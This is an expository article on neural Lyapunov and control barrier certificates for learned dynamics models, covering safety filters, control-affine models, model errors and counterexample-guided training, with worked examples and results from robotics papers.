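# Neural barrier and Lyapunov certificates for learned dynamics models

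## The basics of Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and learned dynamics models

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system is stable or safe in a region if it has certain properties at every state there. Two especially common kinds are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a target, and barrier functions, which prove that it avoids unsafe states. Engineers long worked out certificates by hand, but since about 2018 researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as certificates. Checking a certificate requires the system's equations of motion, and in many applications these are themselves a neural network fitted to recordings of the system. A proof then applies to the fitted network, and it holds for the real system only as far as the two agree.

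Much of the interest in certificates comes from robotics. Developers want to put robots into homes, hospitals and traffic, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes learned robot controllers as hard to interpret, unreliable in situations unlike their training data and vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Each simulation tests such a controller on only one trajectory. A certificate covers infinitely many trajectories, without computing any of them, by requiring an inequality to hold at each state.

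### States, inputs and the closed loop

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. For a pendulum, the state consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity θ'. The control input u is what the actuators apply, here the torque of a motor at the pivot. A differential equation x' = f(x, u) gives the rate of change x' of the state for every state and input. For a pendulum of mass m and length L, with damping b, gravity g and θ measured from upright, x' consists of the angular velocity θ' and the angular acceleration (g/L) sin θ - (b/mL²) θ' + u/(mL²). A computer that samples at fixed intervals often uses a discrete-time model instead, x_next = F(x, u), which gives the state at the next time step from the current state and input.

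A feedback controller is a rule u = π(x) that picks the input from the current state. Substituting this rule into the equation gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, π(x)). Stability and safety are properties of the closed loop, so the same machine can be safe under one controller and unsafe under another. The theorems usually assume that f is locally Lipschitz (its value cannot change arbitrarily fast as its arguments change), which guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state, at least for some time.

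A system with a single number as its state is enough to show most of what follows. Suppose that an engineer has fitted the model

f_hat(x, u) = 0.5x + u

to data. Without any input the state drifts away from zero, and faster the further away it is. The engineer chooses the controller u = -x. The closed loop of the model is then x' = 0.5x - x = -0.5x, whose solution x(0)e^(-0.5t) halves about every 1.4 units of time. The target is x = 0, and states beyond -1 or 1 are dangerous. Here the explicit solution already settles the matter. For a walking robot no such formula exists, and a certificate has to do the work.

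### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state in a region. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory that has not yet reached the target. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of neural certificates, recommends thinking of V as a generalised energy. A system that keeps losing energy must come to rest at the target, where the energy is zero.

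To check the decrease, nobody needs the trajectory itself. By the chain rule, the rate at which V changes as the state moves is

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)),

the gradient of V (the list of its slopes in each direction of the state space) multiplied entry by entry with the dynamics and summed. This quantity is the Lie derivative of V along f. In the example V = x² will do. Its gradient is 2x, the closed loop of the model is -0.5x, and the product is -x², which is negative everywhere except at the target.

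Suppose that a sublevel set, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ c, is closed and bounded and that the three conditions hold throughout it. A trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c on the way. V also cannot level off at a positive value. If it did, the trajectory would stay among states where V falls at no less than some fixed positive rate, and V would eventually drop below zero, which the second condition rules out. So V goes to zero and the state goes to the target. The sublevel set is therefore a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. If V is only guaranteed not to increase, the system stays near the target but may not reach it. If V falls at a rate proportional to its own value and lies between two multiples of a power of the distance to the target, the system converges at an exponential rate.

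The region of attraction can be smaller than the domain on which the Lyapunov conditions hold. Dawson and colleagues state the theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which is right only if no trajectory can leave the domain. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis*, require the sublevel set to lie inside the domain and the conditions to hold throughout the set. Suppose an engineer has checked the conditions for V = x₁² + 9x₂² on the square where both coordinates lie between -1 and 1. A trajectory from (0, 0.9), where V is 7.29, could pass through (1.2, 0.5), where V is 3.69. The trajectory can leave the square while V decreases, and the engineer has not checked the conditions outside it. The largest sublevel set that fits in the square is the ellipse V ≤ 1, which extends only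 to |x₂| = 1/3.

### Barrier functions and forward invariance

Safety is a weaker requirement than convergence. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) borrows the distinction between safety and liveness from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced safety in 1977 as the requirement that bad things never happen. Liveness requires that good things eventually happen. Reaching a target is a liveness property, while never leaving a given set of states is a safety property. A set is forward invariant if trajectories never leave it once they are inside.

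A barrier function h describes such a set by its sign: the states with h(x) ≥ 0 are safe, and h is zero on the boundary. The barrier condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ -α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, most often multiplication by a positive constant γ. The left side is again a Lie derivative, this time of h. Deep inside the safe set, where h is large, the condition lets h fall quickly. As the state nears the boundary, the permitted speed shrinks, and on the boundary itself h may not fall at all. With α(h) = γh the proof takes one line. The condition makes e^(γt) h(x(t)) a quantity that never decreases, so h(x(t)) ≥ e^(-γt) h(x(0)), and a trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 for as long as it exists.

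Earlier work used a simpler condition, that h never decrease anywhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, object that this makes every smaller set {h ≥ c} invariant too, so the state could never move closer to the boundary. In adaptive cruise control, one of their test problems, if h measures the surplus gap to the vehicle ahead, a car under the strict rule could never close the gap, even from a kilometre away. The relaxed condition loses no generality when the safe set is closed and bounded and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, because the existence of a controller that keeps such a set invariant implies that some α satisfies the condition. If the condition also holds outside the set, where h is negative, it forces h to rise there, so the controller drives the state back after a gust or a bad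 measurement pushes it out.

For the example, let h = 1 - x², which is non-negative exactly when x lies between -1 and 1. Its gradient is -2x, so h changes at the rate -2x · (-0.5x) = x² along the model's closed loop. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes x² ≥ -(1 - x²), which simplifies to 0 ≥ -1, so it holds at every x with a margin of 1. Along a trajectory from x = 0.8, h starts at 0.36 and rises towards 1.

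In this case h = 1 - V, and the sublevel sets of any Lyapunov function give barrier functions in the same way. The converse fails, since a system that circles forever at a safe distance has a barrier function for the region it stays in but no Lyapunov function for the centre. Sign conventions differ between papers. Dawson and colleagues make h negative on the safe set to bring out the parallel with V, and the older barrier certificate B is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. Replacing h with -h converts between these conventions and the one above.

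So far the controller was given. When the input is still to be chosen, h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region, at least one allowed input satisfies the barrier condition. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) compares this step to Eduardo Sontag's extension of Lyapunov functions to control Lyapunov functions, where some input must make V decrease. Limits on the input can determine whether h qualifies. At x = 1 the model drifts outwards at a speed of 0.5, and only an input of -0.5 or lower stops it. If the actuator delivers no more than 0.4 in either direction, no allowed input meets the condition there, so h = 1 - x² is not a control barrier function. The smaller safe set between -0.8 and 0.8 still works, because the drift at its edges is exactly 0.4, which the actuator can cancel.

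### Where the dynamics model enters

Two of the three Lyapunov conditions, that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, concern V alone, so checking them requires no knowledge of the system's dynamics. In both the third Lyapunov condition and the barrier condition, the dynamics appear only in the Lie derivative.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) assume that the system's equations are unavailable. They train a small neural network, f_hat, on samples of states and inputs to approximate f, then compute the Lie derivative of V with f_hat in place of f. In general, the result differs from the true Lie derivative by ∇V(x) · (f - f_hat), so a given model error matters more where V is steeper. In discrete time, the decrease condition applies V directly to the model's prediction and becomes V(F_hat(x,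 u)) < V(x), which contains no gradient.

The slope of 0.5 in the running example is fitted, so the real slope may differ. If it is 2, the controller u = -x produces x' = 2x - x = x, and the real state moves away from the target. At x = 1 the true rate of change of h is -2, but the barrier condition requires at least zero. The earlier calculation was correct for the model but does not hold for the real system. A small enough error would do no harm, because the model satisfied the condition with a margin.

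Four objects are now in play, and papers on the subject often use neural networks for several of them at once.

| Object | What it computes | In the running example | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model f_hat | the rate of change of the state, from the state and the input | 0.5x + u | in the proof; on the machine too if there is a safety filter |
| Controller π | the input, from the state | u = -x | on the machine |
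| Certificate (V or h) | a single number, from the state | V = x², h = 1 - x² | in the proof; on the machine too if there is a safety filter |
| Safety filter | the input closest to a proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition | at x = 1, any proposal above -0.5 becomes -0.5 | on the machine, between controller and actuators |

A controller with a proof needs no filter, but a filter can be added to any controller, including one that nobody has analysed, so filters are popular with learned controllers. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem using the Lie derivative computed from the model, so an error in the model changes the inputs sent to the motors. If the model is used only for an offline proof, an error undermines the proof but does not change the machine's behaviour.

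### Why both the certificate and the model are networks

Lyapunov's conditions characterise a good V but provide no method for finding one. For linear systems, some quadratic function of the state works whenever the closed loop is stable, and standard software finds its coefficients by solving a matrix equation. For nonlinear systems, engineers long relied on physical intuition and, as Dawson and colleagues remark, a good deal of luck. Kinetic plus potential energy was a natural first guess.

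Before neural networks, the main automatic method for finding certificates used sums of squares. The polynomial x² - 2xy + 2y² equals (x - y)² + y², so it can never be negative. If the dynamics and the candidate certificate are both polynomials, the certificate conditions become requirements that certain polynomials be sums of squares, and a convex optimiser can search for the coefficients. This method covers many textbook systems but struggles with non-polynomial terms such as the sine in the pendulum equation, although changes of variables sometimes help. The number of terms in a polynomial of degree d in n variables grows like n to the power d. The problem also stops being convex when the engineer searches for a controller and a certificate together. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, add that the optimisers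 work with rounded numbers, so their output is not strictly a proof, and report that sum-of-squares templates were not enough for several of their benchmark systems.

Neural networks loosen these restrictions. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the engineer does not have to guess the form of the certificate in advance. The number of weights in the first layer grows only in proportion to the number of state variables and the width of the layer. Lie derivatives require a gradient, so in continuous time the network needs smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. In discrete time, the piecewise linear ReLU (which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) is enough. Training makes the conditions hold at sampled states but does not prove that they hold in between. That requires a separate check, which for a large network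 can take more computation than the training.

Engineers learn a system's dynamics for different reasons. Sometimes they know the physics but not the parameter values, as with a walking robot whose limbs have changed in mass. Sometimes part of the physics is hard to capture in a usable formula, like the airflow from a quadrotor's own propellers. Sometimes they have little besides recorded data. Even dynamics described as "unknown" are usually partly known. Zhou and colleagues, for example, assume that they know the system's linear approximation near the target and a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics f. Their guarantee depends on this constant because it bounds how fast f can change, which lets them draw conclusions about states where they have no data.

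### A short history

Aleksandr Lyapunov published *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion* in 1892. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo provided a counterpart to Lyapunov's work for invariant sets. He showed, in essence, that a set described by h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h does not decrease on its boundary, as long as the gradient of h does not vanish there. Others later rediscovered the result, including Bony and Brezis around 1970.

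*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) extends the idea to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a plant controlled by software. Its certificate B is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and not increasing wherever B = 0, so no trajectory that begins in a starting state can reach an unsafe one. The paper searches for B with sums of squares. It also allows for a disturbance in the dynamics and requires the non-increase condition to hold for every value the disturbance can take, an early form of protection against an imperfect model.

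Ames and his co-authors gave control barrier functions their present form in the 2010s. In their 2016 paper, they credit earlier work with the first control barrier functions. They introduce, among other things, the relaxed condition with -α(h) and a way to combine safety with a control Lyapunov function, giving safety priority over progress towards the target whenever the two conflict.

Dawson and colleagues trace neural certificates to a 1994 proposal by Prokhorov and to Serpen, who in 2005 first framed the search for a neural Lyapunov function as an optimisation problem. Neither demonstrated a learned certificate, but Noroozi and colleagues did in 2008, for systems with two and three state variables. Interest revived in 2018, when Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to find the largest region of attraction they could for a simulated pendulum with a given controller. A year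 later Chang, Roohi and Gao trained the controller and Lyapunov function together, using a solver to search for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. They obtained larger regions of attraction than with a fixed linear controller or with sums of squares. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate trained neural barrier certificates in 2020, and Zhou and colleagues combined a neural certificate with a learned dynamics model in 2022. Control barrier functions themselves have also reached full-size aircraft: *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns their use on the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet converted for research.

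## Neural models that are linear in the control input, and the safety filters built on them

A safety filter has to solve its optimisation problem at every control step, often a hundred times a second. Engineers keep the problem small by fixing the form of the learned model before training:

x' = f_hat(x) + g_hat(x)u.

The model can depend on the state in any way, but the input enters only through multiplication by g_hat(x), a form called control-affine. Below, f and g without hats are the corresponding parts of the real system. The drift f(x) is the rate of change at zero input, and g(x) is the extra rate of change per unit of each input. With n state variables and m inputs, the model computes n numbers for the drift and n times m numbers for g_hat, using two output layers or two separate networks. Neither f_hat nor g_hat takes u as an argument.

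Most robots driven by motor torques have this form, because acceleration is proportional to force. In the pendulum equation, the torque contributes u/(mL²) to the angular acceleration, and the other terms make up the drift. A car whose tyres reach the limit of their grip is one exception. Another is a simulated F-16, whose response is not linear in the throttle. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) leaves the F-16's throttle to a simple separate controller and filters only the other three inputs.

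### Fitting the model

The most direct method is regression on the rate of change, which adjusts the weights until f_hat(x) + g_hat(x)u is close to the measured x' for each recorded state and input. But few sensors measure x' directly, and differencing the recorded states amplifies noise. If two position readings taken 0.01 seconds apart are each off by a millimetre, the velocity computed from them can be off by 0.2 metres per second.

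The alternative is to train on predictions. A numerical solver integrates the model from one recorded state to the time of the next, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded states. A network trained this way is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). The samples need not be evenly spaced, since the solver can integrate over any interval. However, one-step prediction errors can be small even when the error in x' is large. At 100 steps a second, a model whose x' is wrong by 0.5 mispredicts the next state by only 0.005, but the filter uses x' directly, so the full error of 0.5 enters its calculation.

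When a model predicts several steps ahead, such errors accumulate until they affect the training loss. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) adds a regression loss on x' to a multi-step loss in which the model receives its own earlier predictions. Their simulator supplies x' exactly. They note that on hardware one would have to estimate x' by differencing the recorded states or use the multi-step loss alone.

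### The quadratic program

Inserting the model into the barrier condition gives

∇h(x) · f_hat(x) + ∇h(x) · g_hat(x)u ≥ -α(h(x)).

Write p(x) for ∇h(x) · g_hat(x), which has one entry per input, and q(x) for ∇h(x) · f_hat(x) + α(h(x)). The condition becomes

p(x) · u + q(x) ≥ 0.

Once the sensors have delivered the state, p and q are plain numbers and the condition is a linear inequality in u. With u_des as the proposed input, the filter's problem is to

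minimise |u - u_des|² subject to p · u + q ≥ 0.

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard solvers find its exact solution in a few milliseconds at this size.

With one input, the filter needs no solver. If p is positive, the inequality pu + q ≥ 0 becomes u ≥ -q/p, and the filter returns the larger of u_des and -q/p. If p is negative, dividing by it flips the inequality, and the filter returns the smaller of the two. If p is zero, the input has no influence on h at that moment, so the filter returns u_des when q ≥ 0, and no input satisfies the condition when q < 0.

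In the running example, with f_hat = 0.5x, g_hat = 1, h = 1 - x² and α(h) = h, these formulas give p = -2x and q = 1 - 2x². For positive x, the filter caps the input at (1 - 2x²)/(2x). At x = 0.5 the cap is 0.5, so a proposal of zero passes unchanged. The cap is -0.175 at x = 0.8 and -0.5 at the boundary. At x = 0.8 the state can still move outwards at up to 0.225, the speed at which h falls as fast as the barrier condition permits.

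With several inputs and one constraint, the answer is again a formula. If p · u_des + q is negative, the filter adds to u_des the multiple of p that brings the sum up to zero. Actuator limits and further obstacles each add a linear inequality, and the problem then needs a solver. The inequalities may also contradict each other, as they did in the example when the actuator could deliver only 0.4. Vamsi and colleagues enforce the actuator limits exactly but allow violations of the learned barrier conditions, with a penalty. Their program therefore always returns an input, but the barrier conditions may not hold at every step. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the online program by building the linear constraints into the controller network.

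All of this depends on the model being linear in u. If the model is a general network F_hat(x, u) that takes state and input together, the left side of the barrier condition is nonlinear in u, and the safe inputs can form several disconnected sets. The filter must then solve a nonlinear program, and the solver may stop at a poor solution or run out of time.

Integral control barrier functions, which Ames and co-authors introduced in 2020, recover a quadratic program by treating the input as part of the state. The filter no longer sets u. It sets a correction v to the speed at which u changes, u' = φ(x, u) + v, where φ steers u towards the proposed input. Define

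h_e(x, u) = ∇h(x) · F_hat(x, u) + γh(x).

With α(h) = γh, the barrier condition is equivalent to h_e being non-negative, so it is enough to keep h_e from falling below zero. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h_e is linear in v, whatever the shape of F_hat, so the filter can again solve the program, this time with v as the unknown. The filter now needs the derivatives of F_hat with respect to both x and u, and a starting input that already makes h_e non-negative.

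Vamsi and colleagues learn the dynamics, the barrier and the nominal controller for such a filter. They tested it on a simulated racing car with six state variables. On 200 held-out track layouts, the planner had 12 unsafe episodes without the filter and none with it. The filter ran at over 100 steps a second on one processor core. A conventional barrier filter, built on a simplified kinematic model that does not match the car's dynamics, was unsafe in 29 to 35% of episodes.

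### How much of the model to learn

A control-affine model can be learned entirely or partly from data. Learning all of f_hat and g_hat requires no physics, but the network then has to learn even that position changes at the rate of velocity, and nothing constrains it far from the data. Many groups instead start from a nominal model and train a network to correct it. The full model is f₀(x) + g₀(x)u + d_hat, where the residual d_hat estimates the difference between the nominal model and the recordings, caused for example by wind or a payload. Far from the training data, a well-regularised residual stays small, so the full model stays close to the nominal one.

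A residual that depends on the state alone can correct only the drift. If a sagging battery halves the thrust produced by each command, the error is in g₀, and its effect on the dynamics varies with u, so no function of x alone can match it. Correcting g₀ requires a second output that multiplies the input.

Taylor and co-authors went further and asked what a filter needs to know about the residual. Since only the rate of change of h appears in the program, it is enough to learn the error in that rate. Subtracting the nominal model from the real system gives

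h' = (rate according to the nominal model) + a(x) · u + b(x),

where a = ∇h · (g - g₀) and b = ∇h · (f - f₀). However many state variables the machine has, b is a single number and a has one entry per input. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, apply the same decomposition to V. For a Segway model with four state variables and one input, they count two functions to learn instead of four, taking the relation between position and velocity as known.

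Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, train the networks for a and b in episodes. In each episode, the machine runs under the current controller and records its states and inputs. Numerical differentiation of h along the recording gives approximate values of h', and the networks train on all the data so far. The quadratic program then uses the corrected estimate of h' to produce the controller for the next episode. Data collection and training alternate because a new controller takes the machine to states the old one never reached. To limit this shift, the algorithm blends the new controller with the original one and gives the new one more weight over time.

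In simulation, the Segway's mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15% from the values the controller used. The barrier function h limited a combination of pitch angle and pitch rate. With the nominal model alone, h dropped below zero twice, while the version learned over ten episodes kept it positive. On a physical Segway, with a barrier on pitch rate only and three episodes of data, the original filter again let h go negative and the learned one did not. These results are plots of runs, with no failure rate over many trials. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) continues the Segway work. It treats the error that remains after learning as a disturbance acting on h and derives a worst-case lower bound for h.

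The method assumes that any h that is a valid control barrier function for the nominal model is also valid for the real system. Taylor and colleagues argue that this follows if the real machine has the same actuation capability as the model, and their definition allows inputs of any size. Under input limits the assumption is much stronger. In the running example with inputs between -1 and 1, the model's drift at x = 1 is 0.5, which the actuator can cancel. If the real slope is 2, the drift there is 2, which the actuator cannot cancel however well a and b are learned.

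Learning only a and b also ties the data to one particular h. When the certificate h is a network still in training, its gradient changes at every step, and so do the targets for a and b. Joint training therefore normally requires a model of the whole state's dynamics.

| What the networks learn | Outputs for the Segway | Quadratic program for u? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_hat and g_hat whole | 8 | yes | needs the most data and ignores known physics |
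| residual on the nominal f₀ and g₀ | 4, with known kinematics | yes | needs a reasonable nominal model |
| residual in the rate of change of h | 2 | yes | valid for one h only; needs differentiated data |
| general F_hat(x, u) | 4, from state and input together | no, only for the rate of u | needs slopes of F_hat in x and u |

### Errors in g_hat

An error in g_hat is multiplied by u, so its effect on the predicted rate of h grows with the strength of the filter's correction, while the effect of an error in the drift does not depend on u. Suppose the real g in the running example is 0.5 but the model has 1. At x = 1 the filter applies -0.5, which exactly cancels the drift according to the model. The real rate of change of x is 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25, so the state leaves the safe set.

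If the real g is -1 because someone has swapped two motor wires, the correction pushes outwards, and the state moves at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at the boundary. Once the state is outside, the filter applies a larger correction, -0.78 at x = 1.2, and the state accelerates away. The one-input formula also divides by p, so the filter can command enormous inputs where the network's g_hat passes close to zero and the real g does not.

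Such errors are easy to produce, since ordinary operating data often cannot tell f and g apart. Imagine that every recording of the example comes from the controller u = -x. The data then show x' = -0.5x and nothing else. The model

f_hat = (c - 0.5)x, g_hat = c

fits them perfectly for every number c. The true system has c = 1. With c = 0 the model is stable by itself and its input does nothing, so p is zero and the filter lets every proposal through. With c = -1 the sign is wrong, and at x = 1 the filter accepts any input above -1.5, including those that drive the real state out fastest. Held-out data from the same controller would not expose the mistake, because all these models have zero error there.

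The same ambiguity appears in linear systems theory, where A and B are the matrices for the state and the input. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) finds that when the controller's gain is constant, an observer can infer the combined closed-loop parameters but not A and B separately. A gain that varies over time removes the ambiguity under suitable conditions. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) recovers constant A and B from how the closed loop changes with the gain. Two gains are enough in the one-dimensional example. The controller u = -x gives a rate of -0.5x and u = -2x gives -1.5x, so the slope must be 0.5 and the input coefficient must be 1.

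For nonlinear systems, the input has to vary at or near each state. *Disentangling Drift- and Control- Vector Fields for Interpretable Inference of Control-affine Systems* (2020) proposes repeating short experiments from the same state with different inputs. Subtracting one result from another cancels the drift and leaves g times the difference in inputs. Vamsi and colleagues draw actuator values at random from the admissible range and hold each for a short time, with small jitter, rather than recording a running controller. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues describe their regression as underdetermined because the input varies too little at each state, and they add random noise to the controller. The noise is up to 20% of the controller's output in the first ten of twenty simulated episodes, then shrinks to zero.

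Random inputs are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they are most dangerous near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter intervenes and the accuracy of g_hat matters most. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work unless the test data also contain varied inputs in that part of the state space.

### When the input appears late

So far p was nonzero wherever it mattered. For a drone that must stay at least a distance D from an obstacle at the origin, the natural barrier function is h = |r|² - D², where r is the position. Its rate of change is 2r · v, with v the velocity. The control input, an acceleration, does not appear, so p is zero everywhere and the filter has nothing to choose. Differentiating again gives

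h'' = 2|v|² + 2r · v',

and v' contains the input. The relative degree of h is the number of derivatives after which the input first appears, here two. Taylor and colleagues avoid the difficulty on the simulated Segway by putting the pitch rate into h. At zero pitch rate the input still drops out of h', but the drift term vanishes with it, so q equals α(h) and the condition holds anyway.

High-order barrier functions deal with the general case. For relative degree two, define ψ = h' + γ₁h and require ψ' + γ₂ψ ≥ 0. If ψ and h are non-negative at the start, this keeps ψ non-negative, which is the ordinary barrier condition for h and so keeps h non-negative too. Written out, the requirement is

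h'' + (γ₁ + γ₂)h' + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0,

which is again linear in u. The invariant set is smaller than {h ≥ 0}, because it excludes states that approach the obstacle too fast.

With a learned drift f_hat, the first derivative of h contains ∇h · f_hat, and differentiating again brings in the slopes of f_hat. In general, relative degree r requires r - 1 derivatives of the network. Automatic differentiation computes them exactly, but the network's slope can be far from the real system's slope even where their values agree. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01, yet its slope reaches 1. A bound on the error in the model's values therefore does not carry over to high-order conditions. If a drone's learned residual d_hat enters only the acceleration and h depends only on position, ∇h · d_hat is zero and the slopes of d_hat do not appear at relative degree two. They do appear at relative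 degree three, for instance when the model includes motor lag.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, add a neural-ODE residual to the model in a safety filter's condition and retrain it while the drone flies. The nominal model is a double integrator with acceleration as the input, and the residual depends only on the state. The residual is a weighted sum of three small networks, and each training round adds a new network and discards the oldest. The filter solves its optimization problem 100 times a second while training runs in parallel on the last ten seconds of data. An offline variant is trained before flight, on 40 seconds of data in simulation and 350 seconds on the real drone.

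In simulation, the robot had to follow a circle that lay entirely inside a forbidden sphere, so the filter was always active. An unmodelled force pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away or alternated between the two. In the hardware test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew around a one-metre exclusion zone while a fan blew across part of its path at 18 km/h. The table gives the lowest value of h and the share of time with h below zero, each averaged over ten trials.

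| Filter | Pull towards centre | Push away | Alternating force | Real drone in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no learning | -1.42, 95.8% | 2.34, 0% | -2.78, 44.7% | -0.34, 31.1% |
| online residual | -0.87, 46.8% | -1.61, 37.7% | -2.98, 52.3% | -0.55, 35.3% |
| offline residual | 0.01, 0% | 0.01, 0% | -0.91, 68.5% | -0.24, 15.9% |

Pretraining worked well when the force followed a fixed rule, and it halved the unsafe time in the wind. The online version is harder to justify as a safety measure. On the real drone it did worse than the filter without learning on both measures, and its average low point of -0.55 corresponds to about 0.67 metres from the centre instead of one metre. Under the outward push, the filter without learning was never unsafe because the unmodelled force happened to help, but with online learning there were violations more than a third of the time.

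Pan and colleagues attribute the early violations to a learning delay. They report that training networks of the size used in flight takes 1.33 seconds, during which a drone moving at the speed of the reference circle covers about half a metre, roughly the width of the fan's airstream. They emphasise the later results. After the first 60 seconds in the wind, the drone flew an average of 4.3 centimetres from the boundary with the online version and 8.3 centimetres with the plain filter. That measure ignores which side of the boundary the drone is on, so it mainly shows better tracking. They offer no guarantee for the learned filter and list a probabilistic one as future work.

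High-order conditions can also require more control than the system's limits allow, as So and colleagues show with a double integrator on a line. The position must stay non-negative and the acceleration cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. A typical candidate requires the velocity to be at least -α times the position, for a constant α. With α = 1, a cart at position 8 may approach the boundary at speed 8, but it would then have to decelerate at 8 to keep satisfying the condition. On an unbounded line, only α = 0 keeps the required acceleration within the limit, and it forbids any movement towards the boundary.

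Their remedy is to learn h from rollouts of a controller that already respects the actuator limits. They define h(x) as the smallest safety margin that occurs when this controller runs from x onwards. As time passes, earlier states drop out of this minimum, so h never falls under that controller, and at least one allowed input always satisfies the barrier condition. A neural network learns h from recorded runs, and the quadratic program uses it to filter any other controller. The filtered controller can then supply the runs for the next round of training. In a simulation with two quadcopters and a moving obstacle, two rounds of training left 90% fewer unsafe states than the next best method.

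In the hardware test, So and colleagues flew two custom drones that had to stay within communication range of each other while avoiding Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The nominal controller did not account for either requirement, and the filter steered the drones clear of Spot and kept them in range. The paper documents this with snapshots and a video but reports no failure rate. So and colleagues claim no guarantee unless the learned h is separately verified. They list the need for an accurate dynamics model as a limitation, because model errors may make the filter unsafe on the real system. They say this was not a major issue in their experiments and suggest robust barrier functions, which require the barrier condition to hold for every system near the model, as future work.

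The warning matters more when the model is learned. Vamsi and colleagues label a state safe if at least one emergency manoeuvre, simulated through the learned dynamics, avoids a collision. An error in the model then distorts p and q in the quadratic program and also moves the boundary of the safe set that the filter enforces.

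## Training a certificate with counterexamples

So and colleagues fitted their barrier function to recorded runs, and a good fit at recorded states proves nothing about the states in between. Counterexample-guided training adds a checker that searches those states during training. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use it to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together for systems with known equations of motion. Their loop has five steps:

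1. Draw 500 or 1,000 states at random from the region of interest.
2. Start V from random weights and the controller from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller that engineers compute from a linear approximation of the dynamics near the target.
3. Adjust both by gradient descent on a loss that penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions at the sampled states.
4. Ask a checker for a state anywhere in the region that violates a condition.
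5. If the checker finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 3. If it proves that none exists, stop.

Starting the controller from LQR matters because gradient descent rarely reaches a good controller from random weights.

### The loss

The loss in step 3, which Chang and colleagues call the Lyapunov risk, is

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, -V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)))] + V(0)²,

where the sum runs over the N sampled states. The term max(0, -V(xᵢ)) is zero wherever V is non-negative and otherwise equals the size of the violation. The Lie-derivative term costs nothing where V falls along the trajectory and grows with the speed at which V rises. V(0)² pulls V towards zero at the target. The samples need no labels, because the loss depends only on the inequalities. The controller's weights enter through the Lie derivative, so a gradient step can repair a violation either by reshaping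 V or by changing the input.

Every Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the useless constant V = 0, because the loss does not penalise equality. Chang and colleagues often exclude this solution by adding the term (1/N) Σ (|xᵢ| - αV(xᵢ)), which is meant to enlarge the region of attraction by controlling how quickly V grows with distance from the target. Since |xᵢ| does not depend on any weights, the term as written rewards large values of V, with a strength set by α.

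### Between the samples

Zero loss also leaves room for violations between samples. Take the running example, with the closed loop x' = -0.5x and 21 samples at -1, -0.9 and so on up to 1. The function

V(x) = x²(1 + 0.1 sin(20π|x|))

is positive everywhere except at the target, and at every sample it equals x². At x = 0.9 it falls at a rate of 3.1, so the sample looks excellent. Halfway to the next sample, at x = 0.95, its slope is -3.8, and V rises at a rate of 1.8 as the state moves inwards. Denser sampling is no cure. A grid with spacing 0.1 has 21 points on this line but about 86 million in six dimensions, and a faster wiggle still fits between them. Samples can support a proof only together with a bound on how fast the condition can change from one state to the next.

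Chang and colleagues therefore give the checker the negation of what they want to prove. It looks for a state with

|x| ≥ r and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0).

The checker is dReal, an SMT solver that handles nonlinear functions such as the sine and the hyperbolic tangent. If dReal reports that the formula has no solution, then none exists, and the conditions hold at every state in the region farther than r from the target. Otherwise it returns a state that satisfies the formula up to a small tolerance δ. This state may not actually violate the conditions, but adding it to the training data cannot make a later proof wrong.

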